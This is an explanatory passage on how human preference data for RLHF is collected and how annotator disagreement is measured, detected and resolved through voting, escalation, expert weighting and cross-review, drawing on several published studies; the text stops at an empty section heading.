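# Peer review and expert judgment of disputed items in human preference data

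## How preference data is collected and what happens to disagreement

Human preference data records which answers people prefer. A person, called an annotator, reads a prompt and two answers to it, usually both written by a language model, and marks the better one. The prompt and its two answers are called a preference pair. Developers collect tens of thousands of these judgments for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a language model to give the answers people would choose. They use comparisons because nobody has managed to write a formula for what makes an answer good, but most people can say which of two answers they prefer.

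Annotators who judge the same pair of responses often disagree about which is better. Most projects settle the disagreement by counting votes, or never detect it because only one annotator saw the pair. A project could also have annotators review each other's labels and reasons, debate the item, or refer it to a specialist, and it could give some people's votes more weight. Whether these methods are worth the effort depends on how the usual procedure handles a split vote.

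### From a prompt to a reward

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020) prints a contested pair in full. The OpenAI project trained models to summarise Reddit posts. In this one, a woman planning her wedding dreads shopping for a dress because her mother left when she was fourteen, her future mother-in-law is coming along, and she fears she will cry and give offence. She is also struggling to get her bridal party together. In summary A, she has doubts about trying on dresses and about whether the bridal party can get things done. Summary B mentions only the fear of crying and offending the mother-in-law. The researchers considered A inaccurate, since the woman never says she doubts whether to try on dresses, and B accurate but too narrow to convey the post. Four annotators chose A and three chose B. The researchers picked this pair from ten contested ones to show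 accuracy conflicting with coverage, so it is a clearer example than most, but either vote is easy to defend.

Before comparing the summaries, the annotators wrote down what each one seemed to mean without having read the post, which brought out ambiguities they would otherwise have missed. They then marked on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022), which describes early work at the AI company Anthropic, crowdworkers instead chatted with a model and, at every turn, chose one of two replies to continue from. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how annotators for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, ranked between four and nine answers at once. A ranking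 of K answers contains K(K−1)/2 pairs, so four answers yield 6 pairs and nine yield 36.

Developers discard much of this detail before training. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an RLHF textbook, Lambert describes rating scales with five or eight steps (an even number rules out ties) and notes that developers still reduce the ratings to a binary signal. Bai and colleagues excluded every comparison in which the crowdworker expressed only the weakest available preference, and gave the rest equal weight.

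The binary labels go into a reward model. This is usually a language model whose last layer the developers have replaced, so that it outputs one number, the reward r, for a prompt and an answer. The Bradley-Terry formula turns two rewards into a probability:

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A - r_B))}$$

Equal rewards give a probability of 0.5, a gap of 1 gives 0.73 and a gap of 3 gives 0.95. Only the gap matters, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the probabilities. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise the average of −log P(winner preferred to loser) over all pairs. The developers then train the language model to write answers that get a high reward, and any mistakes the reward model makes about people's preferences carry over into that training.

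Suppose the project records only that A won the wedding pair. The loss on this pair then keeps falling as the gap between r_A and r_B widens, without limit, just as it would if all seven annotators had chosen A. If the project instead enters all seven votes, the loss becomes −4 log P − 3 log(1−P), which is lowest at P = 4/7, or a gap of ln(4/3), about 0.29. A real reward model has to fit thousands of other pairs with the same parameters, so it will hit neither target exactly, but the two ways of recording the vote still pull it towards quite different reward gaps between these summaries.

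### How often annotators disagree

The plainest measure of inter-annotator agreement is the share of items on which two people give the same label. With only two options it flatters them, because two people who toss coins also agree half the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. If two annotators agree on 70 of 100 pairs and each picks A half the time, then by chance both would pick A on a quarter of the pairs and both would pick B on another quarter. So p_e is 0.50, and kappa is (0.70 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.40. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For labels on a scale, a weighted version of kappa counts small differences less than large ones. With quadratic weights on a five-step scale, a difference of one step counts a sixteenth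 as much as a difference of four.

The early preference datasets came with raw percentages.

| Dataset | Who is compared | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Annotators with each other | 72% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers with each other, on a subset | 73% ± 4% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Annotators with researchers, on the same subset | 77% ± 2% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Annotators who produced the training data | 72.6% ± 1.5% |
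| Ouyang and colleagues | Annotators who produced none of it | 77.3% ± 1.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers with researchers | about 63% |

If each answer wins about half the time, 73% agreement corresponds to a kappa of 0.46 and 63% to 0.26. The rows are not perfectly comparable. Stiennon and colleagues ignored comparisons on which either side was indifferent when they checked annotators against researchers, which probably raises the figure. Bai and colleagues measured crowdworkers' agreement with Anthropic's researchers, on about 320 examples, but not crowdworkers' agreement with each other. They also chose workers by how well they wrote rather than by agreement.

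The table gives little reason to blame the hired annotators for these numbers. The researchers who designed the summarisation task agreed with each other no more often than their annotators did. The researchers' agreement ranged from about 65% on the hardest comparisons to about 80% on the easiest, and they attributed much of the noise to comparisons that were difficult and subjective. In the InstructGPT project, annotators who had passed a screening test agreed slightly less often than those who had not taken one.

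More recent figures are scarce because developers publish little of this material. According to Lambert, developers mostly buy preference data from specialised vendors, which deliver it in weekly batches; a smaller contract might run for six weeks and cost about $500,000. As of 2026, he knows of no open model released with all its human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Even published datasets often contain only the winning label for each pair.

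Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diverging Preferences*, obtained and released the individual votes behind two public datasets. In MultiPref, four annotators compared the answers in each of about 10,000 pairs, marking one as slightly or significantly better or calling a tie. In HelpSteer2, which has about 12,000 pairs, three to five annotators gave each answer a separate helpfulness score from 1 to 5. The researchers treated a one-point difference between an annotator's two scores as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one. They called a pair "diverging" if its annotators disagreed about which answer was better and at least one of them had a significant preference.

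By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref diverge (weighted kappa 0.268), as do 24% of those in HelpSteer2 (weighted kappa 0.389). A stricter count includes only pairs where one annotator found A significantly better and another found B significantly better. By that count HelpSteer2 has the higher rate, 15% compared with 11% for MultiPref. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the disagreements to differences in taste and vague prompts, and comparatively few to mistakes.

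The percentage of pairs that appear contested also depends on how many people label each pair. If annotators each pick the more popular answer 84% of the time, independently and on every pair alike, any two of them will agree on 73% of pairs, about the rate in the InstructGPT data, but a group of four will be unanimous on only half. A pair labeled by one person can't show any disagreement. Stiennon and colleagues sent most comparisons to one person and kept only 10 to 20% of each annotator's questions in a shared pool, for calibration. In a dataset built that way, most of the contested pairs have only one label, so nobody can tell which they are.

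### What becomes of a split vote

When an item has several votes, projects usually use majority voting, in which the answer with the most votes becomes the label. Zhang and colleagues describe this as standard practice in training reward models. Four annotators can split two to two, so the project then needs another rule. A good argument for majority voting is that three votes are more reliable than one if each annotator has a better than even chance of being right and they err independently. On the part of the summarisation data with enough shared comparisons, taking the most common of three labels raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%. The researchers still usually paid for one label per pair, because the same money then bought labels for more pairs.

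A majority label does not record the margin of the vote. Zhang and colleagues tested whether this matters by training reward models separately on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and checking them on 500 pairs held back from training. Ideally, a reward model would give similar rewards to two answers that divide people, so that a small gap would indicate a likely split. The researchers measured how well the gap distinguished pairs that divided people from pairs they agreed on, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect result. Bradley-Terry models trained on majority labels scored 0.458 on MultiPref and 0.482 on HelpSteer2, which means the gap was about as large where people were split as where they agreed.

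Training on each vote separately did not help, with scores of 0.438 and 0.489, although the arithmetic of the wedding pair suggests that it should. On MultiPref, models trained this way became less confident even where annotators agreed, with the average probability for the favoured answer dropping from 0.79 to 0.67. So the majority vote is only part of the problem. A model that gives each answer a single number cannot separately represent how much people differ about it.

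An even simpler way to handle disagreement is to delete the disputed items. *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) presents a benchmark for testing reward models on text, images, video, audio and 3D objects. Three doctoral students in computer science labelled each pair against a written criterion. The team threw out 23% of the items because the criterion was invalid, and then 15% because the labels conflicted, which left 3,725 pairs. This is defensible for a test set, since it is hard to mark a model wrong on a question the annotators could not settle. But the remaining test is made up of the easier cases and cannot show how a reward model behaves on the others. Disputed items are also removed from training data. The original public release of HelpSteer2 omitted the samples with high disagreement, as Zhang and colleagues note.

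Some evidence suggests that discarding labels loses useful information. When Stiennon and colleagues filtered their training data, the reward model's accuracy generally fell. Low-confidence labels improved the model less than confident ones, but keeping them was still better than dropping them. Excluding annotators with poor agreement did not help either. However, the study filtered only individual labels and whole annotators, and did not test removing pairs with a split vote.

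Averaging annotators' scores records a disagreement as an intermediate value. In *ACTREVIEW*, Ma, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write feedback on scientific papers and had two annotators compare its output with that of other systems on 200 examples. They scored a win for their model as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, then averaged the two annotators' scores. If one annotator preferred their model and the other preferred the rival, the example scored 0.5. They averaged to avoid forcing a winner, and this can have changed the totals only slightly, because the annotators made identical choices in 93% of judgments. But two annotators who both see a tie also produce 0.5, so that score doesn't show whether the annotators disagreed, or why. *ACTREVIEW* used averaging to evaluate finished models, and the equivalent in training is a soft label, which records the share of votes for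 each answer.

When building their test set, Ma and colleagues used escalation instead of averaging. Two annotators decided whether an author's reply to a reviewer really answered the criticism and contained a concrete revision, and marked the passage that did so. If they disagreed about keeping the item or about the passage, a third person decided. The change of method makes sense, since whether a reply contains a concrete revision has a checkable answer more often than which of two texts is more useful, the question the team settled by averaging. Escalation requires another reading of every contested item. It also replaces two opinions with a third, so unless the project stores the original labels, a user of the data cannot tell a hard case from an obvious one.

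### Alternatives to counting votes

None of these routines, except sometimes escalation, looks at the reasons behind the votes. Four other procedures can.

In cross-review, annotators first label an item on their own and give a written rationale, then judge each other's labels and rationales in a second round. In discussion, they exchange arguments and may change their labels afterwards. Adjudication is a separate escalation procedure in which another person or a panel, often with more expertise, settles the contested item. Expert weighting leaves the votes unchanged but gives more influence to annotators whom the project knows, or estimates from their record, to be more reliable. It can work from the labels alone.

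Discussion sharply increased agreement among the researchers on the summarisation project. They agreed on about 95% of the comparisons they had discussed with each other, but otherwise on only 65 to 80%. Agreement rates cannot show whether discussion also made the labels better.

Proposals to make more use of specialists are sometimes called "expert valuation". The term can mean giving expert judgment more weight in the final label, or recognising experts' work and paying for it properly. A project can do one without the other. For example, it might count a physician's vote on a medical answer three times but pay her the same piece rate as everyone else, or pay her well but let two laypeople outvote her.

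## Why annotators disagree and how contested items are found

Reviewing a split vote helps only if there is a mistake to find, such as a false statement that one annotator overlooked and a colleague can point out. If one annotator prefers short answers and the other prefers long ones, both can still be right after they discuss their reasons. A project that wants to do more than count votes therefore needs to know what usually causes splits and how to identify the items worth paying to review.

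### Ten causes of disagreement

Zhang and colleagues give the most detailed account of what causes disagreement in preference data. They read 100 randomly chosen diverging pairs from each of two datasets, MultiPref and HelpSteer2, and sorted the disagreements into ten causes in four classes. Three of the researchers then applied these categories to another 50 pairs from each dataset. A pair can have several causes, so each column below adds up to about 160%.

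| Class | Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task underspecification | Prompt has several valid readings | 20% | 22% |
| Response style | Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Response style | Format | 20% | 32% |
| Response style | Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Response style | Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Refusals | Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Refusals | Capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Refusals | Comply versus refuse | 5% | 4% |
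| Refusals | Refuse versus refuse | 20% | 0% |
| Errors | Hallucinations, degenerate outputs and other errors | 14% | 24% |

Length is the most common cause of disagreement in both datasets. Disputes over safety appear only in MultiPref, which takes some of its prompts from an Anthropic dataset built to test harmlessness. The mix of causes therefore depends heavily on what the users asked. The samples are small, so differences of a few points between the columns mean little.

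The three researchers agreed only moderately when they applied their own categories. Kappa was 0.59 on MultiPref and 0.58 on HelpSteer2 when only identical sets of causes counted as agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, another chance-corrected measure, was 0.68 and 0.62 with partial credit for partly overlapping sets. The researchers inferred the causes from the prompts and answers, and the annotators who cast the votes might have named different ones.

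The prompt "Pretend you are a postgresql server," which refers to a database program, is an example of an underspecified prompt. In one answer the model introduces itself as a server and lists its virtues, and in the other it prints the program's command prompt and waits for input. Someone who wants to practise database commands will prefer the command prompt, while someone who wants role-play may prefer the introduction. A database expert could not settle which answer is better, because the prompt does not say what the user wanted.

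Verbosity is an easier source of disagreement to recognise. Suppose a user asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer is a 356-word discussion of the factors to consider, and the other is a 53-word explanation that the choice depends on the person. Neither is wrong, so annotators will choose according to the length they prefer.

In one dispute over refusal, a user asks which concepts to include in a video game they are designing, in which the player overthrows the US government. The model refuses in one answer and responds enthusiastically in the other. Two annotators can agree on all the facts and still differ about how cautious a model should be. A developer can settle this disagreement, unlike a difference of taste, by writing a policy, but doing so will overrule some of the annotators.

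In the example of an error, a user asks for an algorithm to find a generator of the multiplicative group of integers modulo n, which is a number whose powers produce every member of the group. Modulo 7, for instance, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so 3 is a generator. One of the answers recommends the Sieve of Eratosthenes, which lists prime numbers and does not find generators. An annotator who knows number theory will notice the error at once, but one who doesn't may miss it because the explanation is fluent and names a respected method.

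### Errors in answers and errors by annotators

The "errors" in this taxonomy are faults in the model's answers. An annotator makes an annotation error when their reason for the label is invalid. Someone who chooses the Sieve answer because they believe it solves the problem has made an annotation error. Someone who notices its mistake but finds the other answer even less useful has a valid reason for the same choice, and a disagreement with that person is human label variation. Zhang and colleagues allow for both, noting that errors can be hard to detect and that people differ about how much an error matters.

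The other classes can hide annotation errors too. An annotator might choose the short necklace answer because they like brevity, or because they stopped reading the long one after two lines. A researcher who reads the pair later will attribute the disagreement to verbosity in either case. Zhang and colleagues find that factors such as verbosity, complexity and vague prompts influence over 75% of the disagreements. This is good evidence that a reasonable person could have chosen either answer in most diverging pairs, but weaker evidence that the annotators chose for good reasons.

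A project should correct annotation errors but keep legitimate differences between annotators, because overwriting those differences loses information. Labels alone don't show which is which, so the VariErr project collected annotators' reasons and had other annotators judge them.

### When an annotator has no settled preference

Both explanations assume that the annotator would choose the same answer if asked again. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) question this in *Position*, drawing on survey research going back to the 1960s. In that research, people who were asked the same political question months apart gave answers that were only weakly related. Many respondents seem to have had no opinion and answered to be polite or to avoid looking ignorant.

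The researchers distinguish four kinds of response. A non-attitude is an answer from someone with no preference. The annotator assembles a constructed preference on the spot from whatever seems relevant, so a different wording or a different day may produce another answer. A measurement artifact comes from the task itself, such as from confusing instructions. A genuine preference stays fairly stable over time and across equivalent wordings.

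To test stability over time, they used PRISM, a dataset in which people score chatbot answers on a 100-point scale. They found 44 cases in which a person had scored the identical answer to the same prompt more than once, with scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 57% of these as non-attitudes, 32% as constructed preferences, 9% as artifacts and 2% (a single case) as a genuine but unsettled preference. One annotator scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model, which could seem balanced or evasive. The percentages apply only to these inconsistent ratings, not to all ratings in the dataset.

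In *PluriHarms*, 100 people scored how harmful various prompts are. Three pairs of prompts with the same meaning were used to test whether wording affects a person's scores. The two scores a person gave to a pair were within 15 points of each other in 71% of cases and more than 30 points apart in 17%. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded version. Only one researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and with just three pairs, the percentages could easily differ for other prompts.

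Their most striking result is that removing highly inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. They measured inconsistency by grouping the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and computing for each annotator and theme

$$\text{inconsistency} = \frac{\text{variance of the annotator's scores within the theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of the same annotator's scores}}$$

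A value near 1 means the annotator's scores vary as much within the theme as across unrelated prompts. The researchers split the annotators at the median, repeatedly drew five at a time, and recorded whether a majority scored each prompt above 50. In the appendix, they report that the verdict changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the more consistent half instead of from everyone, and on 11 when they drew only from the less consistent half. If the 18.6% combines these two counts, the effect of removing the inconsistent annotators is smaller than 18.6%.

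Another weakness of the measure is that prompts on one theme can differ greatly in how harmful they are. An annotator who gives 10 to a question about preventing self-injury and 90 to a request for methods will have a high variance within that theme but may simply be paying attention, while someone who gives both 90 will look consistent. This may partly explain why the more consistent annotators scored prompts as 13 points more harmful on average. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering annotators this way would produce a better reward model. The result does show that the choice of annotators can decide a close vote, but neither demographics nor political views predicted inconsistency well enough to be much help in choosing them.

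Their data also consists of scores for single answers and prompts. *PluriHarms* (2026) covers only English prompts and annotators in the United States, who never compared two answers. A small test in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) is closer to ordinary preference data. Participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT, and one answer in each pair drew on stored facts about them. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They chose the same answer 51 times (68%).

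If that figure held for preference data generally, two annotators with identical tastes, each as inconsistent as these participants, would also agree on about 68% of pairs. Early preference projects measured only slightly more agreement between different people, 73%, so inconsistency alone could produce much of the disagreement that looks like a difference of opinion. Ten people are too few to establish this, and they could also answer "about the same" the second time, which counted as a change. But when two annotators disagree, a project should not assume that either would make the same choice a week later.

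Annotators can also disagree consistently because they interpret the question differently. One might take "helpful" to mean informative, while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. Each will repeat their own judgments, so a retest won't reveal the misunderstanding. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that this kind of disagreement calls for a clearer question, whereas a real difference in values might call for a model that adapts to its users.

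### Whether the item or the question causes the split

If some pairs are hard for everybody, a project could identify them once and treat them carefully after that. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025) tested this in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, a paper for the CoMeDi workshop on annotation disagreement. They recruited 33 graduate students in computer science to judge 720 pairs from Anthropic's preference data, half about helpfulness and half about harmlessness. Two students judged each pair in two formats at different times. One format had them score each answer separately from 1 to 5, and the other had them pick the better answer and mark how much better it was. The instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined.

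The format hardly affected how much the students agreed (weighted kappa was 0.48 for separate scores and 0.43 for comparisons), but it did affect which items they disagreed about. Dsouza and Kovatchev called an item ambiguous if the two students' judgments were at least three steps apart, as they were for about 10% of the separate scores and 13% of the comparisons. The overlap between the ambiguous items in the two formats was only 0.25, on a scale where 1 means the same items appear in both. They conclude that very few items are ambiguous for everyone, and that the format and the choice of annotators matter more than the item.

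The low overlap is partly to be expected, because two votes are a poor test of whether an item divides people. Even if the students had done the same task twice, some of the disagreements would have moved to other items, and the study has no such repeat for comparison. The overlap is still higher than the roughly 0.1 that two unrelated lists of this size would have by chance. Individual students also changed their answers between formats. They gave exactly the same preference in only 60% of cases, but reversed it in just 12%. In the remaining cases, they answered "no preference" in one of the formats.

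Pooling the judgments gave each pair four labels instead of two, but agreement on the ambiguous pairs was still no better than chance. Asking the question differently therefore seems a poor way to settle a dispute, though it is useful for checking whether the dispute depends on the wording of the task.

### What three votes can reveal

A common way to find contested items is to collect three votes on each item and review those on which the votes differ. If 90% of people would prefer answer A, three randomly chosen annotators are unanimous with probability 0.9³ + 0.1³ = 0.73, so the item is sent to review 27% of the time. If people are evenly divided, three annotators are unanimous with probability 2 × 0.5³ = 0.25, so this method misses about a quarter of the most divisive items.

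If 800 of 1,000 items are of the 90% kind and 200 are evenly divided, on average 216 of the 800 will split, and so will 150 of the 200. The project flags these 366 items, and only 41% of them are evenly divided. A review will just confirm the vote for most of the other 216, because the two-to-one majority has already picked the popular answer in about 194 of them.

Collecting more votes helps only if the project also changes its rule for flagging items. With five votes, an item on which 90% of annotators would agree still has a 41% chance of at least one dissenting vote, so flagging every split produces a longer list with a smaller share of evenly divided items. Flagging only three-to-two splits works better. To collect fewer votes, a project can start with three on every item, add two more only for items that split, and keep those that end three to two.

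| Rule | Total votes | Items flagged | Evenly divided items among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three votes, flag any split | 3,000 | 366 | 150 (41%) |
| Five votes, flag any split | 5,000 | 515 | 188 (36%) |
| Five votes, flag 3–2 only | 5,000 | 190 | 125 (66%) |
| Three votes, two more on splits, flag 3–2 | 3,732 | 171 | 113 (66%) |

The cheaper version uses 732 extra votes instead of 2,000 and produces an equally clean list, but it misses 12 or 13 more of the evenly divided items. The best rule depends on the cost of review. If an expert charges fifty times as much as an annotator, a few hundred extra votes cost far less than the 195 reviews they avoid. If the review is a quick second look by a colleague, a project may prefer the long list because it misses fewer evenly divided items.

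Real items don't fall into just two kinds, and annotators' errors are not independent. If three people who don't know number theory judge the Sieve answer, they may all choose it for the same bad reason, and no rule based on disagreement will flag the item. A project can guard against this by adding a random sample of the unanimous items to the review, which would also catch some evenly divided items on which the annotators happened to agree.

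### Confidence, repeated questions and entropy

Extra votes are expensive, so projects also look for cheaper ways to find contested items. The cheapest is to use the annotator's own confidence, which many preference tasks already record. In the retest from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants chose the same side again in 74% of the 46 pairs where they had first called an answer "much better" and in 59% of the 29 pairs where they had called it "slightly better". The difference is in the expected direction, but with so few pairs it could be due to chance. The researchers then tested their models only on the "much better" pairs.

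Low confidence can flag pairs on which an annotator has no strong preference, but it misses pairs that provoke strong and opposite reactions, because each annotator is sure of their own choice.

Repeating questions to the same annotator directly measures how consistent their answers are. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5 to 8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items in between, so that each annotator has at least 15 to 20 repeats. In their example, five annotators label 2,000 items each at $0.50 per label, and repeating 5% adds $250 to a budget of $5,000. The cost is low because these repeats only identify inconsistent annotators. Finding the items on which annotators tend to change their answers would cost more, because several people would have to repeat the same items.

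For items with many votes or many possible labels, vote entropy summarises how widely the votes are spread. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, use this version:

$$D = \frac{-\sum_c p_c \log_2 p_c}{\log_2 n}$$

Here p_c is the share of votes for label c, and n is the number of voters. D is 0 if all the voters agree and 1 if each picks a different label. With six voters, a five-to-one split gives 0.25 and a three-to-three split gives 0.39, which is the highest possible score with two labels. A cut-off chosen for a task with many labels would therefore be wrong for preference pairs. With three voters and two labels, entropy only shows whether the vote was unanimous, since every two-to-one split gets the same score.

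### Using disagreement between language models

The voters can also be language models, which cost far less than people. A project could have several models label every item and send people only those on which the models disagree. This works if models tend to disagree on items that people also find difficult, and the evidence on that is mixed.

A single language model is not much use for finding contested items. Zhang and colleagues had one judge pairs from their datasets, with the option of declaring a tie. On MultiPref it picked a winner in 74% of the diverging pairs and 73% of the pairs on which people agreed, so whether it picked a winner did not indicate a dispute. On HelpSteer2 the figures were 57% and 65%, a small difference.

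Several models together disagree often enough to serve as a filter. *JudgeProfile* (2026) compares 21 language models as judges of 50,013 pairs of answers. On average, two models agreed on 74% of the pairs, but on only 50% of the 11,524 pairs that the researchers had selected as subjective. These figures don't show whether people disagree on the same pairs. In the CoMeDi study, they mostly did not. The overlap between the items that were ambiguous for the students and those that were ambiguous for pairs of models was below 0.07. But Dsouza and Kovatchev used models with at most 8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They also inferred each model's preferences from how predictable each answer was to the model, which is an indirect measure of quality. When they asked four of the models how difficult an item was to judge, the replies did not track human disagreement either.

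He and colleagues had more success on a different task, which was to label each of the tutor's utterances in mathematics tutoring transcripts with one of 30 teaching moves. Two education experts had written a codebook that defined the labels and explained how to apply them. The researchers had six models, each from a different company, label 6,595 utterances with an early version of this codebook, and used entropy to measure where the models disagreed. They chose different companies because models from the same company gave much more similar labels.

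The researchers then tried three ways of using the experts' time. The experts edited a revised codebook that a model had drafted, answered a model's questions about unclear rules, or labelled 120 disputed utterances between them, without seeing the models' labels, and gave a reason for each label. In the last two cases, a model then rewrote the codebook using the experts' input. To test each codebook, the researchers had the six models use it to label 4,032 new utterances and compared the combined result with the labels that the two experts had agreed on.

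| Codebook | Time per expert | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Early version | – | 53.4% |
| Revised by a model alone | – | 53.1% |
| Experts edited the model's draft | 0.9 hours | 52.0–53.7% |
| Experts answered questions | 3.0 hours | 55.2–60.5% |
| Experts labelled disputed cases with reasons | 2.8 hours | 64.9% |
| Experts' own final version | about 300 hours (their estimate for the whole project) | 57.8% |

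The improvement was greatest where the models had disagreed most. For the ten most disputed labels, the F1 score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) rose from 0.295 to 0.568 when the experts labelled cases and gave reasons. With the experts' final codebook, it was 0.429. In a separate check on 825 utterances, the more the models disagreed, the less accurate their majority label was.

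Three hours of work did not really replace 300, however, because the experts had already finished the six-month project and drew on everything they had learned from it. The study shows that an expert's reasons are more useful than an expert's edits, but it cannot show how much was gained by choosing disputed cases, because it has no condition in which the experts labelled randomly chosen utterances. It is also one project with two experts, and it was not about preferences. A similar procedure might suit disputes over refusals, where a developer can turn an expert's reason into a written rule, but it is harder to see what rule would settle the necklace question.

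The same idea could be used to route preference pairs, keeping the models' label where they agree and sending the rest to people. The closest evidence is in *Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026), a study of grammar correction. The researchers used three votes from language models to decide which of two corrections was better, kept the unanimous pairs as training data and discarded those that split two to one. Four people then judged 50 pairs of each kind, and they agreed with each other more often on the pairs where the models had been unanimous. Where the people reached a consensus, the models' label matched it on 77.4% of the pairs with unanimous model votes and 57.9% of those with split votes.

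Split votes therefore mark the pairs on which a human label would change the most. But the researchers discarded those pairs instead of having people relabel them for training, so they did not measure how much sending them to people would have helped. Even when all the models agreed, they contradicted the human consensus in more than a fifth of cases, and a project that sent only the split pairs to people would miss those cases.

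## Annotators judging each other's labels and reasons

Annotators who disagreed about an item have already read it, so asking them for a second look takes the least extra work. In cross-review, they also see each other's reasons for the first time. For instance, if someone chose the answer that recommends the Sieve of Eratosthenes, a colleague can tell whether the choice was a mistake only by reading the reason given for it.

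In *VARIERR NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) tested cross-review on a different kind of data, natural language inference (NLI), to separate annotation errors from human label variation. In NLI, annotators read a premise and a hypothesis and decide whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or leaves it open (neutral). The researchers expect the procedure to work for other tasks but did not try it on any.

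### Two rounds, at least a month apart

The researchers drew 500 items at random from part of ChaosNLI, an earlier collection in which 100 crowdworkers had labelled each item. The four annotators were master's students in computational linguistics and the paper's first author. In the first round, each annotator worked alone, gave each item every label that seemed right, and wrote a one-sentence rationale for each label. This produced 1,933 rationales.

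At least a month later, the same four people received all 1,933 rationales without names and judged whether each one made sense for its label, answering "yes", "no" or "I don't know". They also judged their own rationales, and may not have remembered which were theirs. In total, they made 7,732 validity judgments. They did not have to agree on a final label, which is the main difference from ordinary adjudication.

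A rationale is self-validated if its author says "yes" to it in the second round. It is peer-validated if at least two of the other three annotators do. One item shows how a rationale can pass one of these tests and fail the other. According to the premise, newspapers might charge only 5 or 6 cents for each preprint, because an extra copy costs them very little. The hypothesis is that preprints can cost up to $5.

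| Author | Label | Rationale, in short | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 | Annotator 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Entailment | $5 for a piece of newspaper | no | no | no | **no** |
| 1 | Neutral | The premise gives only the lowest price | **yes** | yes | yes | yes |
| 3 | Neutral | The premise gives no maximum | yes | yes | **yes** | yes |
| 2 | Contradiction | The premise says 5 or 6 cents, not $5 | no | **no** | yes | yes |

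The judgments in bold are the annotators' judgments of their own labels and reasons. Annotator 4 withdrew the entailment label, and the others rejected it too. Annotator 2 also withdrew the contradiction label, rightly, because a price that starts at 5 cents could still reach $5. But annotators 3 and 4 accepted the rationale for that label, so it is peer-validated but not self-validated.

Weber-Genzel and colleagues call a label an error if none of the annotators who chose it stand by their own rationale. In this example, entailment and contradiction are both errors, and neutral remains.

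On other items, more than one label passes review. In one premise, Tommy brings a picture down "with terrific force on his head", and the hypothesis is that Tommy hurt his head. Three annotators chose entailment. One of them also chose neutral, because "his" could refer to somebody else, and upheld both labels on review. A majority vote would have removed the neutral label even though the premise is ambiguous.

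### How much of the disagreement was error

The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, again with partial credit for overlapping sets.

| | Rationales | Different labels per item | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 1,933 | 1.76 | 0.35 |
| Self-validated only | 1,712 (89%) | 1.50 | 0.50 |
| Peer-validated only | 1,601 (83%) | 1.28 | 0.69 |

Part of the rise from 0.35 to 0.69 with cross-review comes from removing labels, so the higher figure is not evidence that the labels have improved. In the newspaper example, self-validation removes the labels of annotators 2 and 4 rather than changing them to neutral, which leaves only annotators 1 and 3, who agree. Peer-validation favours agreement even more directly, because it keeps only what a majority of the other annotators accept.

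Counting each different label once per item, the annotators gave 878 labels to the 500 items, 378 more than if each item had only one. Self-validation removed 129 labels, about a third of that excess. So most of the variation remained even when annotators could read everyone's reasons and take back their own.

The paper also reports that 188 items (37.6%) contain self-identified errors. This figure must rest on a looser definition of error, because 129 erroneous labels cannot be spread over 188 items. It presumably includes every item on which an annotator did not stand by one of their own rationales, even if the label itself was not counted as an error. For example, all four annotators chose contradiction on an item about Jesuits in Asia. One later answered "I don't know" to her own rationale, but the other three stood by theirs.

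ChaosNLI took the items that VariErr uses from an older dataset because the original annotators had given them two or three different labels. They therefore resemble contested items that a project has already flagged for review. Both figures are a reasonable first guess for such items, at least in NLI, but neither is an error rate for ordinary data.

Annotators who wrote rationales and the peers who reviewed them often rejected different ones. The writers rejected 61 of their own rationales for the neutral label, 35 of which their peers had accepted. The peers rejected another 92 that the writers stood by. A project using this procedure has to choose whose judgment to follow. Letting peers decide allows the majority to remove an unusual but valid reading, much as in a vote on the labels, while letting annotators judge their own rationales allows them to keep mistakes they are sure about.

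Preference data would make this choice harder. A reviewer can check an NLI rationale against the premise, and could likewise check the claim that the Sieve finds generators. But if an annotator writes "I chose the necklace answer because it is short", the reviewer has nothing to refute. Cross-review can confirm that both sides of such a dispute have a valid reason, which is useful to record, but it will rarely reduce the number of labels.

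### How reliable the verdicts are

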